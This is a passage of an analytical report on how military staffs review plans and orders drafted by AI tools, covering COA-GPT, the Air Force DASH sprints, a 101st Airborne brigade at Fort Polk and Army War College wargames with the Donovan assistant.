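Without human feedback, the text-only version scored higher on average than the earlier AI methods, one of which had trained on 112,000 simulated battles. The version that also received an image did about as well as those methods. With feedback, the average score rose and the plans varied less. The best version still scored 3.4% below a human expert, who played the scenario 15 times.

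The casualties look worse for COA-GPT, which lost more friendly units than the other methods even after feedback. The human expert lost the fewest and destroyed the most enemies. Goecks and Waytowich suggested that this was because COA-GPT gives each unit one command at the start, whereas the expert and the other AI systems could react throughout the battle. This explanation is plausible, but it also means that the 3.4% gap doesn't compare two planners, since the human was playing in real time with a mouse and keyboard and nobody asked them to commit to a plan in advance. The casualty result also gives commanders a reason to be wary of summary scores, because this one weights a lost friendly unit the same as a destroyed enemy one.

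The feedback is the part of the study most like review, but it was scripted. To make the comparison fair, Goecks and Waytowich gave every plan the same two corrections, whatever was in it, so nobody had to read a plan, find its weakness and decide what to change. The first correction was to send both aviation units against the enemy's aviation unit. The second was to have only the scout unit control one of the bridges and to send the other ground forces in two groups towards the enemy's artillery.

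The experiment showed that the model could follow corrections and that these two corrections improved the score. Even an excellent reviewer would have been wasting their time if the model had ignored the corrections or broken other parts of the plan while making them. But the corrections came from people who knew the scenario well, and the same advice could make a plan worse against an enemy who moved. A test of review would plant flaws in the plans and let planners who don't know the scenario write their own corrections.

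### Capstone 6

By July 2026, the laboratory was presenting COA-GPT as an experimental platform for studying how soldiers and AI plan together. Planners could now draw on a shared map to show the software what they wanted, according to the U.S. Army's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* (2026). Amar Marathe, the programme's manager, said that communicating intent clearly to machines across a team was a major scientific hurdle. An arrow on a map is harder to misunderstand than a typed sentence about two groups and a bridge, so drawing could reduce errors in the draft, though planners might still miss those that remain.

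The laboratory said that the system could cut planning from days or hours to seconds. Those seconds are the time it takes to generate a plan. In the 2024 paper, which used a game with 16 units, a final plan took a few minutes once the commander's input was included.

The laboratory issued the release on 24 July, five days before the experiment ended, and it contains no results. The laboratory says that soldiers regularly take part in experiments with the system and that their feedback shapes it, but not what they corrected at Fort Irwin or how many plans they rejected. It listed these questions for future research: how generative AI changes the traditional responsibilities of planning staffs, which new cognitive skills planners need, and how to organise the work.

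These questions matter to anyone who relies on human review. If planners stop developing courses of action themselves, their main job may become judging the machine's, a skill they may have learned by making plans. The laboratory rightly treats the matter as unresolved. Meanwhile, the Army is fielding other AI-supported command software. At the end of Capstone 6, it announced that its Next Generation Command and Control system was ready to spread across the force, and *Army leaders* (U.S. Army, 2026) emphasised how much faster commanders would decide. That system is separate from COA-GPT, for which no later results have turned up, including any scores like those the Air Force has released for machine-made courses of action.

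## The Air Force DASH experiments

The U.S. Air Force's Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH) is a series of two-week events in Las Vegas in which software teams write planning tools and military crews try them out. In the third sprint, in September 2025, the Air Force judged 97% of the best tool's courses of action viable, meaning feasible to carry out and tactically valid, compared with 48% of those that people made in the same experiment. The conditions were deliberately hard on the people, and neither published figure measures how well anyone checked the software's plans.

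### How a sprint works

The operators were mainly air battle managers, who decide during a fight which aircraft and weapons go where. Their plans are smaller than a brigade's. A typical plan covers a strike on a single target and the refuelling, jamming and intelligence support it needs, and the crew has minutes to produce it. The Air Force's Advanced Battle Management System Cross-Functional Team leads the series. It uses a model that divides command and control into 52 choices, according to DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*, and each sprint in 2025 covered one function of that model.

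Before the first sprint, the Air Force Research Laboratory (2025) invited developers to watch a crew make decisions in a simulated battle and then write software to help with them. According to Henley (2025) in the official release *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions*, the crew worked through one battle with its usual tools and later a similar but not identical one with the new software. An assessment team compared speed and accuracy to measure the software's benefit.

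The crews worked without the software first, so practice may explain part of any improvement. By the end, they had spent days on similar problems and had explained their work to the developers. The software did not exist at the start, so the organisers couldn't have reversed the order, but they could have repeated the human-only run at the end. No public account mentions a repeat.

| | DASH-1 | DASH-2 | DASH-3 |
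|---|---|---|---|
| Date | April 2025 | July 2025 | September 2025 |
| Operators | American and Canadian | American | American, Canadian and British |
| Software teams | Four companies, one Air Force team | Six companies, one Air Force team | Six companies, one Air Force team |
| Task | Work out what could be done about an object, such as striking, rescuing or resupplying it | Rank the available weapons for a target | Build full courses of action, with supporting forces and timing |
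| Time limit | Not published | One hour for the main reported run | One hour |
| Type of AI | "Agentic", otherwise not named | Not named | Probably LLMs in some tools |

(SIGNAL Media's *Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’* puts DASH-2 in September and DASH-3 in December, but the captions on the Air Force's own photographs support the dates above.)

The releases don't state how many judges there were, what criteria they used, or whether they knew which plans came from software. The assessors in GIDE 9 reportedly did not know. DefenseScoop's *Air Force experimenting with AI microservices during new battle management wargame series* reported that the host unit, the 805th Combat Training Squadron, analyses the results of each sprint and passes them to Air Force leaders, so the judges were probably people who know the work.

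The type of AI is also mostly unknown, partly because the Air Force kept the companies anonymous. Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment* described the DASH-1 tools as agents, which act without waiting for a prompt, but did not identify them as LLMs. Some DASH-3 teams probably used LLMs, because the organisers discussed the risk of LLM hallucination when they presented the results. Nobody has said publicly what kind of program scored 97%.

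### DASH-1: speed for the team, errors for the machine

Colonel Christopher Cannon, who then led the office, reported results from an initial analysis of DASH-1. With the software, the crew's average decision time fell by a factor of seven. The software responded to more than twice as many problems as people alone and generated three times as many valid solutions. Its errors were "on par with human error", which Cannon considered not bad for a week of coding.

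The speed in this account is for people working with the software, but the errors are the software's alone. The release has no error rate for the crew's final decisions. The crew may have made fewer mistakes than people working alone if it caught most of the software's errors, but it made more if it caught none and added a few. Breaking Defense summarised the result as more decisions without a loss of quality, which is a stronger claim than Cannon's figures support.

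### DASH-2: on par with people, but not fully viable

In DASH-2, when a tasking appeared on the battle manager's screen, the software produced a ranked list of weapons that could deal with the target, often with reasons. Henley reported in *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* that the software made recommendations in less than ten seconds, generated 30 times as many options as people alone, and was about as accurate as they were. One change to one vendor's algorithm would have raised its share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%.

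Days after that release, Major General Robert Claude, the Space Force's representative on the project, gave reporters a more cautious account. He said the operators had taken about 16 minutes to produce three courses of action and the software had produced ten in roughly eight seconds, but the software's options "weren't necessarily completely viable". In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, he gave an example in which the software proposed using an infrared-guided weapon in cloudy weather. Captain Steven Mohan, one of the battle managers, told DefenseScoop that the tools would also give inaccurate results or fail to recognise a particular message.

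The release and Claude's account can both be true. If people also propose plans that would fail, software with the same error rate is on par with them and still needs checking. But the release doesn't give the human error rate, and "on par" means little without it. In DASH-3, software on par with people would have failed more often than it succeeded. At the same error rate, software that produces more plans also produces more bad ones. If 30% of plans are bad, a crew that makes three will produce about one bad plan, and a program that makes ten will produce about three.

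The speed figures are harder to reconcile. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) calculated from Claude's numbers that the software was about 400 times faster per plan, and contrasted this with the sevenfold gain in DASH-1. However, only the sevenfold figure includes people's time. Colonel John Ohlund, who had succeeded Cannon, told DefenseScoop that the machines' recommendations came sixteen times faster. That would cut 16 minutes to one minute, not eight seconds. He may have been counting some of the operators' time too, or averaging over all the tools.

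### What a reviewer needs to know about a cloud

An infrared-guided missile homes in on its target's heat, which cloud can block. Suppose an enemy rocket launcher threatens the bridge on Route South Dakota. The software recommends an aircraft that is within range, carries a missile able to destroy the launcher and can arrive in ten minutes. All of this may be true, but the plan fails if the missile is infrared-guided and cloud hides the launcher. The recommendation doesn't mention this, so the reviewer must know how the missile finds its target and whether it will be cloudy over the bridge in ten minutes.

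The errors Claude described were of this subtle kind, Breaking Defense reported, rather than attempts to send tanks on air missions, which someone with no military training could catch. In his example the software left out a factor but invented nothing, although The War Zone used the word "hallucinations" in its headline. The Air Force may have been responsible for the omission. A person would have thought of the weather unprompted, but Lieutenant Colonel Shawn Finney, who commanded the host squadron, told DefenseScoop that some of the software's wrong answers arose because the organisers had not supplied any weather variables.

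A trained battle manager could probably catch the infrared error. The same person might miss errors involving the Army missile-defence batteries, Navy destroyers, satellites and cyber operations that DASH-2 also included. Staff Sergeant Jacob Mucheberger told DefenseScoop that he didn't have the training to make full use of the other services' systems. He valued the software because it would suggest options he would not have thought of, but those are also the options he is least able to check.

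DefenseScoop reported that seeing the software's reasons gave battle managers more confidence, but confidence is useful only if it is higher for good plans than for bad ones. The reasons given for choosing a missile, like the source references in GIDE 9, may not reveal a factor the program left out.

Major General Luke Cropsey, who ran the Air Force's command-and-control programmes, favoured starting with narrow uses in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*, because operators then have a fairly good intuition of what the results should look like and can check the AI's work against it. By that standard, software that chooses among only the Air Force's own weapons is a better place to start than software that chooses among all forces' weapons.

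### DASH-3: 97% against 48%

In DASH-3, the task changed from ranking weapons to writing whole plans. The problems ranged from familiar ones, such as planning an airstrike or finding a new base for aircraft whose own base was damaged, to more obscure ones, such as protecting a disabled Navy vessel adrift. Henley reported in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that people typically took around 19 minutes to produce courses of action, and that 48% of their options were viable. The software took less than a minute, and 97% of the best tool's options were viable.

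Ohlund, who had announced the result, explained its limits in an interview for Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment*. The organisers deliberately took the operators out of their comfort zone by giving them an hour to solve problems that involved several services. Most of the operators had trained for air operations, and one was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The 48% therefore partly reflects people doing work that a real headquarters would give to a specialist, if one was available.

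The operators also worked without their usual data. Real performance figures for weapons are classified, and getting new software approved for classified networks can take months, so the organisers substituted unclassified approximations. People and software received the same briefing of about 20 pages, which included tables of missiles and jammers with their chances of success. This favoured the software, which can look up every number, while people under pressure forget some of them. Experience may even have hurt the operators, because someone who planned with a missile's real range from memory could have lost marks if the approximation was different.

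The stress was also deliberate, because Ohlund wanted a realistic environment in which operators had to decide immediately. That is a reasonable way to study decisions in battle, but the result is weak evidence about staffs that have a day to plan.

The most important caveat is that the winning tool's time of "under one minute" excludes human staff work done before the run. Its developers had normalised all the data, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the narrative parts of the briefing into a form the program could use. None of the accounts covers how long this took or whether the operators could also use the cleaned version. The preparation could also introduce errors, since a wrongly copied missile range could spoil every plan that used the missile.

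The comparison also sets the best of several tools against the human crews as a whole. The Air Force did not publish scores for the other tools or for the best crew, or say how many plans the judges scored. If the percentages are simple proportions, the judges must have scored at least 21 human plans, the smallest number that can give 48% after rounding, and at least 29 plans from the best tool. If 10 of 21 human plans were viable, the underlying human rate could plausibly be anywhere from 28% to 68%, still far below the best tool's 97%. The best tool very probably did beat these people on these problems, but it may not beat experienced crews who have their own data and a familiar task.

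It is also unclear whether DASH-3 tested the kind of error that Claude had described. The simulation could not fully include weather, so people introduced it by hand, for instance by announcing that an airfield had closed. If they gave this information to the operators but not the software, the judges may have graded the software's plans as if the weather were clear. Ohlund said that his team observed no hallucinations, which is encouraging but doesn't rule out this error, because a plan can ignore the weather without containing a hallucination.

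First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, an operator, called some of the outputs "about 80% solutions" and a good foundation. She seems to have treated them as drafts to finish. No public account of DASH-3 gives more detail about how people reviewed the outputs. It isn't known whether the judges counted such a draft as viable, or whether they would have scored her finished version higher. Ohlund said none of the tools was ready for operational use.

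### Three hundred solutions per problem

In DASH-2, two vendors' programs each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in one hour, or about 300 per problem. Suppose that 70% of them are valid, the rate that one vendor reached in that sprint. Then 90 of the 300 are invalid. At 97%, the best rate in DASH-3, 9 are invalid. (DASH-3 had a harder task and different software, so combining its rate with the DASH-2 volume is only an illustration.)

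Nobody has marked the invalid solutions, so a reviewer has to check all of them. At one minute per solution, that takes five hours per problem at either rate. All 20 problems take 100 hours, so 100 people would have to work without a break to keep up with one program. One minute may be enough to check a line that pairs a missile with a target, but it would be far too little for the longer summaries produced at a staff college.

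No crew would read all 300, of course. The software ranks its solutions so that people can look at the top few:

| Solutions read per problem | Time per problem | Time for 20 problems | Expected invalid solutions per problem at 70% validity | At 97% validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 5 hours | 100 hours | 90 | 9 |
| 10 | 10 minutes | 3 hours 20 minutes | 3 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 3 minutes | 1 hour | 0.9 | 0.09 |

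With three solutions per problem, one person can keep up. The reviewer also needs to find only one sound plan and can ignore the rest. If errors are independent and 70% of solutions are valid, the chance that all three are bad is $0.3^3$, or less than 3%.

But the errors may well have a common cause. A program without weather data won't rank infrared weapons lower on a cloudy day. If the nearest aircraft all carry them, all three shortlisted solutions could fail, while a radar-guided missile that would work is ranked fortieth. The reviewer then has to notice the problem and ask for an option that is not on the screen. A shortlist of solutions that use different weapons would be safer than the top three by score.

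Errors that share a cause can also be easier for the reviewer to remove. For the vendor at 70%, one faulty algorithm accounted for at least two thirds of the invalid recommendations. At 300 solutions per problem, that would be at least 60 of the 90 invalid ones. An operator who spots the pattern can exclude them all at once, for example by filtering out infrared weapons.

Claude's figures also show how much time the software's speed leaves for checking. In the 16 minutes that a crew needed to produce three plans without the software, it could get ten plans and spend 95 seconds checking each, or get three and spend more than five minutes on each. If it spent one minute checking each plan, ten checked plans would take just over ten minutes. The crew would then be about five times faster per plan than it was without the software, rather than 400 times.

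Ohlund told SIGNAL Media about a similar division of labour. With a "human-on-the-loop", the computer makes all the recommendations and ranks them, and the person "will then just make some final decisions". This makes the ranking one of the most consequential parts of the software, because it determines what people see. The public results include validity scores for recommendations but do not compare the top three with the rest.

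### The sprints of 2026

In May 2026 the Air Force combined the three functions in one event, the Multi-Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (MASH). According to DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, one company's program identified what could be done about an object, another's ranked the means of doing it, and a third's built the courses of action. Chaining programs compounds their errors. If each step is right 97% of the time, errors are independent, and neither people nor later steps correct them, about 91% of the final plans are free of errors. At 90% per step the figure is 73%, and at 70% it is 34%. A check after the first step would be valuable, but it is unclear from the accounts whether the crews made one.

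Henley, in *Space Force Integrates with Air Force in AI Sprint*, reported that the operators served as "expert evaluators" who probed the software's logic for limitations and told the developers sitting behind them what they found. This is the closest the series came to explicitly assigning people to find errors, but Henley doesn't report how many they found. The operators were also helping to improve the tools they were evaluating, which made them less independent as evaluators.

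Captain Adam Sochia, a battle manager, said a tasking had taken his crew 50 minutes to an hour the week before, and that with the software they could complete five or six in that time. This is close to the fivefold gain calculated above for a crew that spends a minute on each plan. His figure is an impression rather than a measurement, but it includes the crew's time as well as the software's. Ohlund told DefenseScoop that the data analysis was not finished and that early trends showed much faster decisions. No viability scores from MASH have been found.

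The Air Force announced the end of another DASH on 8 September 2026 (Edwards, 2026, *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment*). It was probably the sprint on positioning and supplying forces for which the Air Force Research Laboratory had requested proposals in May (*Call 02 DASH*, 2026). This time, software showed operators and vendors live measurements of each run, with and without the tools (Henley, *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*). The release doesn't include the measurements.

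The scenario included changes to the rules of engagement during the battle. Such a change can make a recommendation unlawful a minute after the software produces it, so logging whether crews withdrew those recommendations would directly measure their review. Ohlund wants future sprints to include ambiguous problems with no perfect answer. These problems would be more like real staff work, but judges would find it harder to agree on which answers are viable.

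### What the judges scored

In DASH-3, judges scored people's plans and the software's plans, but the Air Force did not publish a score for the combination it intends to use, in which people review what the software proposes. Elizabeth Frost, a research psychologist at the Air Force's 711th Human Performance Wing, which studies human performance, told the Dayton Daily News (*Air Force advances AI tools*) that such human-machine teams will be able to outperform any person or machine working alone.

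That is plausible for a tool whose plans are viable 70% of the time, but it is a demanding claim for one at 97%. Suppose a reviewer judges 100 of the best tool's plans and is right about 80% of the good ones and 80% of the bad ones. The reviewer catches two or three of the three bad plans but also rejects about 19 of the 97 good ones. The remaining plans are 99% viable, which is an improvement if there are plenty to choose from. If the reviewer rewrites the 19 good plans instead of dropping them, the result could easily be worse than the software's own. A reviewer who learns that nearly all their objections were mistaken may also stop objecting.

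The assumed 80% may be too high. The reviewers would be people like the DASH-3 operators, and fewer than half of the plans those operators made themselves were viable under those conditions. Recognising a good plan is usually easier than making one, but not knowing what a Navy destroyer can do makes both harder.

The wing may already have some of the missing numbers, because it collected data on the operators' performance, workload and teamwork in DASH-2. Its findings have reached the public through press releases and interviews with Frost. No technical report from the wing has turned up, though one may exist.

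The emphasis on plans fits the purpose of the series. In a notice for a forerunner in September 2024, the Air Force Research Laboratory wrote that the analysis should yield vendor-neutral requirements for future software. To write those requirements, the laboratory needs to know which plans fail and why, but not how many failures the operators would catch.

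## A brigade staff that drafted its orders with AI at Fort Polk

In April 2026 an American brigade staff used AI to draft three complete operations orders during a mock campaign at Fort Polk, Louisiana. Three captains on the staff wrote for the Modern War Institute about how they produced the drafts and what kinds of mistakes their colleagues found in them. The captains are judging their own headquarters, and they give no figures for the checking.

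The staff belonged to the 3rd Mobile Brigade of the 101st Airborne Division. It was at the Joint Readiness Training Center (JRTC) at Fort Polk from 7 to 17 April, according to Hewitt (2026), in *101st ABN DIV (AA) Test TEWS‑I Integration on Infantry Squad Vehicle*. Visiting brigades there fight a resident opposing force nicknamed Geronimo. Captain Chris Lajeunesse was both an operations planner and the brigade's innovation officer, so he was probably assessing a method he had helped set up.

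The brigade's commander, Colonel Ryan Bell, also described the staff's use of AI when he spoke to reporters in June. Wright (2026) published the transcript in *3rd Mobile Brigade Combat Team, 101st Airborne Division Continuous Transformation*. Bell agrees with the captains about what the staff used AI for and that it saved time. He doesn't mention errors in the drafts, but nobody asked about them, and most of the questions were about drones.

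### Twenty-three hours per order

Each order took the staff about 23 hours. Under the one-third rule, that is fast enough if the unit has at least 69 hours between receiving a mission and starting it. Bell said brigades at JRTC usually publish their defence order at about the time Geronimo sends out its reconnaissance, and his staff finished its order 72 hours before that. Breaking Defense's *Army Air Assault brigade found AI tools ill-suited to tactical planning* (2026) applies the 72-hour figure to the battalions' orders, but in the transcript Bell is talking about the brigade's order.

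The captains write that most brigade staffs are much slower, though they give no times for any other brigade. Practice may also explain part of the speed. By April the staff had spent a year working AI into its planning, and a year of rehearsal would probably make a staff faster with any tools.

The two accounts differ on how quickly the brigade could issue its first warning order, which tells the battalions what is coming. The captains say it went out within an hour of the division's order arriving, while Bell said the brigade could do it in under half an hour. Bell may have been describing the best case, or the draft may have been ready after half an hour and people spent the other half checking it. Neither account breaks the time down.

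### From a spoken plan to a draft

The captains think their most important use of AI was turning speech into an order. They describe it for a defensive operation:

1. The lead plans officer, the commander and the operations officer worked out the concept by hand at a map.
2. In the twelfth hour of planning, the plans officer put on a headset and talked through the plan in sequence, including the terrain, routes, objectives and branches (alternatives in case events take a different turn). The intelligence and fire support officers added details. This took 20 minutes.
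3. A transcription tool turned the talk into text.
4. A second AI tool, set up with the structure of Army orders, rewrote the transcript in the prescribed format. The first draft was ready 30 minutes after the talk.
5. The section chiefs, who run the staff's sections for intelligence, supply and other subjects, checked the draft.

The staff therefore had a draft by about the thirteenth hour, some ten hours before the order went out. It also had other work in that time. Bell said the staff spent a little over four hours on average wargaming its plans, and some of that may have come after the draft. Checking the draft could have taken anywhere from 20 minutes to most of a working day.

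This method makes review easier than it was for the Air Force crews in Las Vegas, who had to judge plans that a program had devised. At Fort Polk, people had made the plan, and some of the checkers had probably heard it explained an hour earlier, so they knew what the draft should contain. The method also avoids anchoring on a machine's proposal, since the tool proposed nothing. But, as with proofreading one's own work, familiarity can hide errors. An officer who knows that the battalion is supposed to hold the northern bridge can easily read "southern" and not notice.

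Errors can enter at each step. A plans officer standing at a map will sometimes point and say "from here to here", and the transcript will record only the words. The transcription can also be wrong, especially with military names. The Army's transcript of Bell's interview calls one of his battalions "Kurhe", which is almost certainly Currahee, the nickname of its regiment. Journalists on the same call also recorded some of his sentences differently. In the transcript, Bell says he put AI on the staffs "where we could manage it", but DefenseScoop's *101st Airborne unit put ‘steel’ between soldiers and the breach* (2026) quotes him as saying "where we could control it". That difference is harmless in an interview, but a wrong word in an order can send a battalion to the wrong place.

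The drafting tool may then add material that isn't in the transcript. Twenty minutes of speech is roughly 3,000 words, and a brigade order with its annexes is usually much longer, so the rest has to come from the division's order, standing formats or text the model generated without a source. A checker can find the drafting tool's changes by comparing the draft with the transcript, but needs the recording or somebody who was in the room to find a transcription error. The captains don't say which of these the section chiefs used.

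### The other uses, and one refusal

The staff also used AI for four other jobs:

- When the division's order arrived, a tool extracted the specified and implied tasks, the limits on the brigade, the command relationships and the deadlines.
- During mission analysis, a separate tool turned the source documents into a structured draft that the operations officer could take into the briefing.
- Once the plan was settled, a tool drafted warning orders, paragraphs and timelines, and helped keep them consistent when the plan changed.
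- The brigade's executive officer had a tool write awkward questions about the plan, such as what happens to the artillery schedule if the main attack breaks through 30 minutes early. He took them to a staff meeting.

The last of these carries the least risk because a foolish question wastes only a minute of the staff's time, while a mistake in an order may send someone to the wrong place.

Bell also described a use that would be much harder to check. Each staff section built its own bot on top of a language model, and the intelligence section's bot processed more than 25,000 reports from drones and their crews in ten days, or about one every 35 seconds, day and night. Nobody could have reread them all, so the staff could have checked the bot's summaries only by sampling reports or by noticing when a summary contradicted something they already knew. Neither Bell nor the captains say whether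 the staff did either.

The staff did not let AI develop courses of action. Bell's reason was that language models "don't really understand three-dimensional space", so the work needs a skilled staff. At this stage a headquarters decides where to concentrate its forces and how much risk to take, and the captains think people should make those choices whatever the software can do. The staff also kept AI out of the commander's intent, decisions to fire and the signing of orders.

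These reasons could lead to different policies later, because a tool that handled terrain well would answer Bell's objection but not the captains'. U.S. Army researchers are working on such tools, including COA-GPT. The rotation doesn't show how badly AI would have done, because the plans officer never asked it for a course of action. Bell may have been drawing on trials earlier in the year, but he didn't describe any.

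Some of the errors in the draft orders do fit his view, since two of the four kinds concern space and movement.

### Four kinds of error

| Error in the draft | What a checker has to compare it with | What could follow if it got through |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong unit designation | The task organisation, which lists the units under each headquarters | One battalion prepares for another's task, and the right one doesn't know it has the task |
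| Inverted phase lines | The map overlay and the direction of movement | Artillery fires into an area that friendly troops have already entered |
| Invented name for a control measure | The division's order and the brigade's own overlay | Two units agree to meet at a place that is on neither unit's map |
| March time wrong by 30 to 60 minutes | The distance, the speed and the length of the column | A unit arrives after the one it was meant to relieve has left |

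The captains named fratricide, missed linkups and a breakdown in synchronisation as possible results. The particular cases in the table are illustrations.

Looking up unit designations and names takes patience but little judgment. An ordinary program could do most of it by comparing every name in the draft with an approved list. The list has to include names the brigade created, or the program will flag those as inventions too.

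Errors in phase lines are harder to spot. A phase line is a line on the map that units use to coordinate, for instance by reporting when they cross it. The captains don't explain "inverted", but the draft most likely had two lines in the wrong order. Suppose Phase Line Elm runs along the near bank of the river on Route South Dakota, Phase Line Oak runs two kilometres past the far bank, and the artillery may fire beyond Oak without asking first. If the draft swaps the names, the artillery may fire without asking at anything past the near bank, including the battalion that has just crossed the bridge. Both names are real and the sentence reads well, so only someone who looks at the map will see the problem.

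Checking a march time means redoing the calculation. Say a battalion leaves at 0400 to relief the company guarding the bridge, 24 kilometres away. It drives at 16 kilometres an hour in the dark, and its column is 8 kilometres long. The last vehicle arrives after

$$\frac{24}{16} + \frac{8}{16} = 2 \text{ hours}$$

so the relief is complete at 0600. The draft says 0500, because the tool used the daytime speed of 24 kilometres an hour and ignored the length of the column. A checker who only tests the arithmetic will find that 24 divided by 24 is indeed one hour. If the error stays in, the company drives off at 0500 as ordered. The first vehicle of the relief reaches the bridge at 0530, so nobody guards it for half an hour.

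A checker who notices the wrong speed but forgets to allow for the length of the column will change the time to 0530. That is better, but the company would still leave when only the first vehicle had arrived. To find both mistakes, the checker needs the unit's night driving speed and the number and spacing of its vehicles, none of which are in the sentence under review.

All four kinds of error are mistakes in what the tools wrote. The captains list no omissions, such as a task from the division's order that the draft left out. The tools may not have omitted anything important, but omissions are hard to spot, so the captains could have missed some.

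### Was it discipline?

The captains write that the section chiefs caught the errors because they refused to treat the machine's output as validated, and that this reflected "training and discipline, not luck". There is good reason to believe part of this, that the drafts contained errors and that people found some of them, because the captains favour using AI aggressively and reporting invented names and inverted lines made their case harder to argue.

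The claim about discipline is much harder to support. The captains don't say how many errors there were, so nobody can work out a detection rate. They also don't say how long the checking took, and they had no comparison brigade that used the same tools with less discipline. They say the tool extracted tasks from the division's order with fewer errors than people make by hand, but they don't give the error counts needed to compare the two.

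Other explanations are at least as plausible. The chiefs may have found the errors because the errors were easy to find, because they knew the plan, or because they had up to ten hours. Conditions also helped. The captains concede that their tools ran in a "benign, connected, unclassified training environment". According to Bell, the main command post, which did most of the planning, stayed at an airfield for the first four days, and Geronimo never located it during the rotation. The people who had to check the phase lines were not under shellfire, although Bell also said that the command posts moved every 18 to 30 hours. After the first four days, a 23-hour planning cycle would often have included a move.

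The captains don't mention anyone searching the published orders for errors that the chiefs had missed, which is the most important gap in their account. There were probably several chances to find such errors. The battalions had to turn each order into their own, and Bell said that they had time to rehearse the defence. The podcast notes for the Joint Readiness Training Center's *The Crucible* describe rehearsals as a way to expose gaps in planning. If a battalion had discovered in rehearsal that a phase line was in the wrong place, it would have called the brigade, which would have sent out a correction. The error would then have done no harm, but the section chiefs would still have missed it.

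With only three orders, one officer could probably have gone through those calls and corrections in a day and counted how many arose from a mistake in the original order rather than a change of plan. That count would be a minimum for the errors in the released orders, because some may never have been noticed.

The results on the ground are weaker evidence. Bell said the defence held against three chemical attacks and an attempt to breach it with robots. He also said one battalion moved 17 kilometres around Geronimo undetected, and he credited its training and leadership more than its technology. An order full of serious mistakes would have made both outcomes less likely. But battalions with three extra days can repair a mediocre order, and a defence can succeed even if one march time is wrong by half an hour.

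### Validators and version control

The captains recommend three controls, which they call a prerequisite for using AI. The first is a named validator for each class of product. For example, one officer would answer for every timeline and another for every fire support paragraph. This goes further than the Pentagon's rule that a human is always accountable, because everyone knows in advance who has to check what. It also keeps five officers who read the same draft from each assuming that another has checked the march times. But neither this control nor the Pentagon's rule specifies how the officer should check the timeline.

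The second is version control, a record of which draft is current and what has changed. AI makes this more important because it makes documents easy to regenerate. Suppose a chief corrects an invented name in the third draft, and the plans officer then has the tool produce a fourth from the original transcript. The tool may invent the name again, and the chief may not check it because the third draft was already corrected.

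The third is a single source of truth, an agreed list of the unit designations, control measures and timings that all the products use. It would help with all four kinds of error because the validator would have something reliable to check against. But if the list has the wrong speed for night driving, every timeline will be wrong in the same way, and comparing the timelines with each other won't reveal the error.

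It is unclear whether the brigade had these controls in April. The captains present them as advice to others, and the section chiefs seem to have acted as validators whether or not a document named them. The rotation didn't test the controls, which would have required producing some orders with them and some without. The captains nevertheless write that a brigade that adopts AI without the three controls is worse off than one that doesn't adopt it. Their own brigade's experience counts against that claim if it lacked the controls; if it had them, the claim may be right, but the rotation doesn't show it.

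They also advise writing the limits on AI into standing procedures, teaching officers how to validate output, and rehearsing planning without the tools in case the connection fails. Bell had done something similar with the brigade's infantry, having units run their first live-fire exercises without digital systems and add them later. Writing an occasional order by hand would also keep the section chiefs in practice at the calculations they need for checking AI output.

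Another approach is to prevent some errors before drafting. Instructions for a corps-level staff practicum, published on DVIDS, the US military's media service, require the AI model Claude to ask for the unit's designation, the name of the operation and any existing order if the user hasn't supplied them. That should keep the model from guessing a designation, but it could still copy one wrongly, so somebody still has to check.

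### What the trainers say

The centre's observer-coach-trainers are best placed to confirm or correct the captains. They are experienced soldiers who accompany each visiting unit and tell it what it did badly. No report by them on this brigade's AI drafts has turned up, nor has an account from another brigade with a count of errors. An observer-trainer at the Army's centre in Hohenfels, Germany, discussed the arrival of AI in a Modern War Institute podcast, but the episode notes don't mention how staffs check what the AI writes.

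In notes on brigade planning dated 27 March 2026, eleven days before the rotation began, the Joint Readiness Training Center at Fort Polk blamed friction during operations on vague guidance, inconsistent graphics and a lack of version control. The notes don't mention AI. In earlier notes, it warned against assuming that skipping planning steps saves time. Staffs at Fort Polk were therefore publishing orders that didn't match their maps before this brigade arrived with its bots, and some of the errors on the captains' list might have appeared in a draft written without AI.

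## Army War College wargames with the Donovan assistant

In July 2025 a team of officers in a wargame at the U.S. Army War College asked AI for a plan, which the brigade at Fort Polk never did. The team accepted a plan that ignored the limits on its resources. After the players discovered the flaw, one of them still answered that the machine had approved the plan. This is probably the clearest public example of someone on a military staff deferring to a language model, although it rests on a single remark.

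The Army War College, a school for senior officers in Carlisle, Pennsylvania, reported on three events that year with Donovan, Scale AI's planning assistant. Lieutenant Colonel Blair Wilcox, who teaches there, co-wrote the main accounts of all three, so they don't independently confirm one another.

### A week with US Army North

In late May, officers from U.S. Army North used Donovan in a week-long game at the secret level. U.S. Army North is a theater army, which runs the Army's side of operations across a region, here North America. Its plans deal with ports, fuel stocks and long movements. The college ran the game with CDAO and GIDE, which paid for the licences. According to the summary of "Centaur in Training", a paper by Wilcox and his colleague William Barry in the US Army War College's *Issue Papers*, it was the first classified wargame about war plans at the theater-army level.

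The wargamers found that Donovan guessed at calculations, reasoned poorly about geography and remembered little of earlier exchanges. Wilcox and Pfaff explained that Donovan would guess a movement time from its database, although a language model has no database of movement times and predicts digits the same way it predicts words.

Donovan's weakness in geography made its movement times less accurate, because they depend partly on the distance by road. A staff could have supplied the right speed and still received a bad answer if Donovan had guessed the distance. Colonel Bell's complaint a year later about language models and three-dimensional space was probably about a similar problem.

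The memory fault is harder to spot in a single draft. A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and Donovan did not reliably retain information outside it. If a planner tells the tool on Monday that a certain bridge can't carry tanks, a draft on Thursday may still route tanks over it, and the planner may not check because they remember correcting the error. Users therefore have to keep their own list of corrections and enter it in each session.

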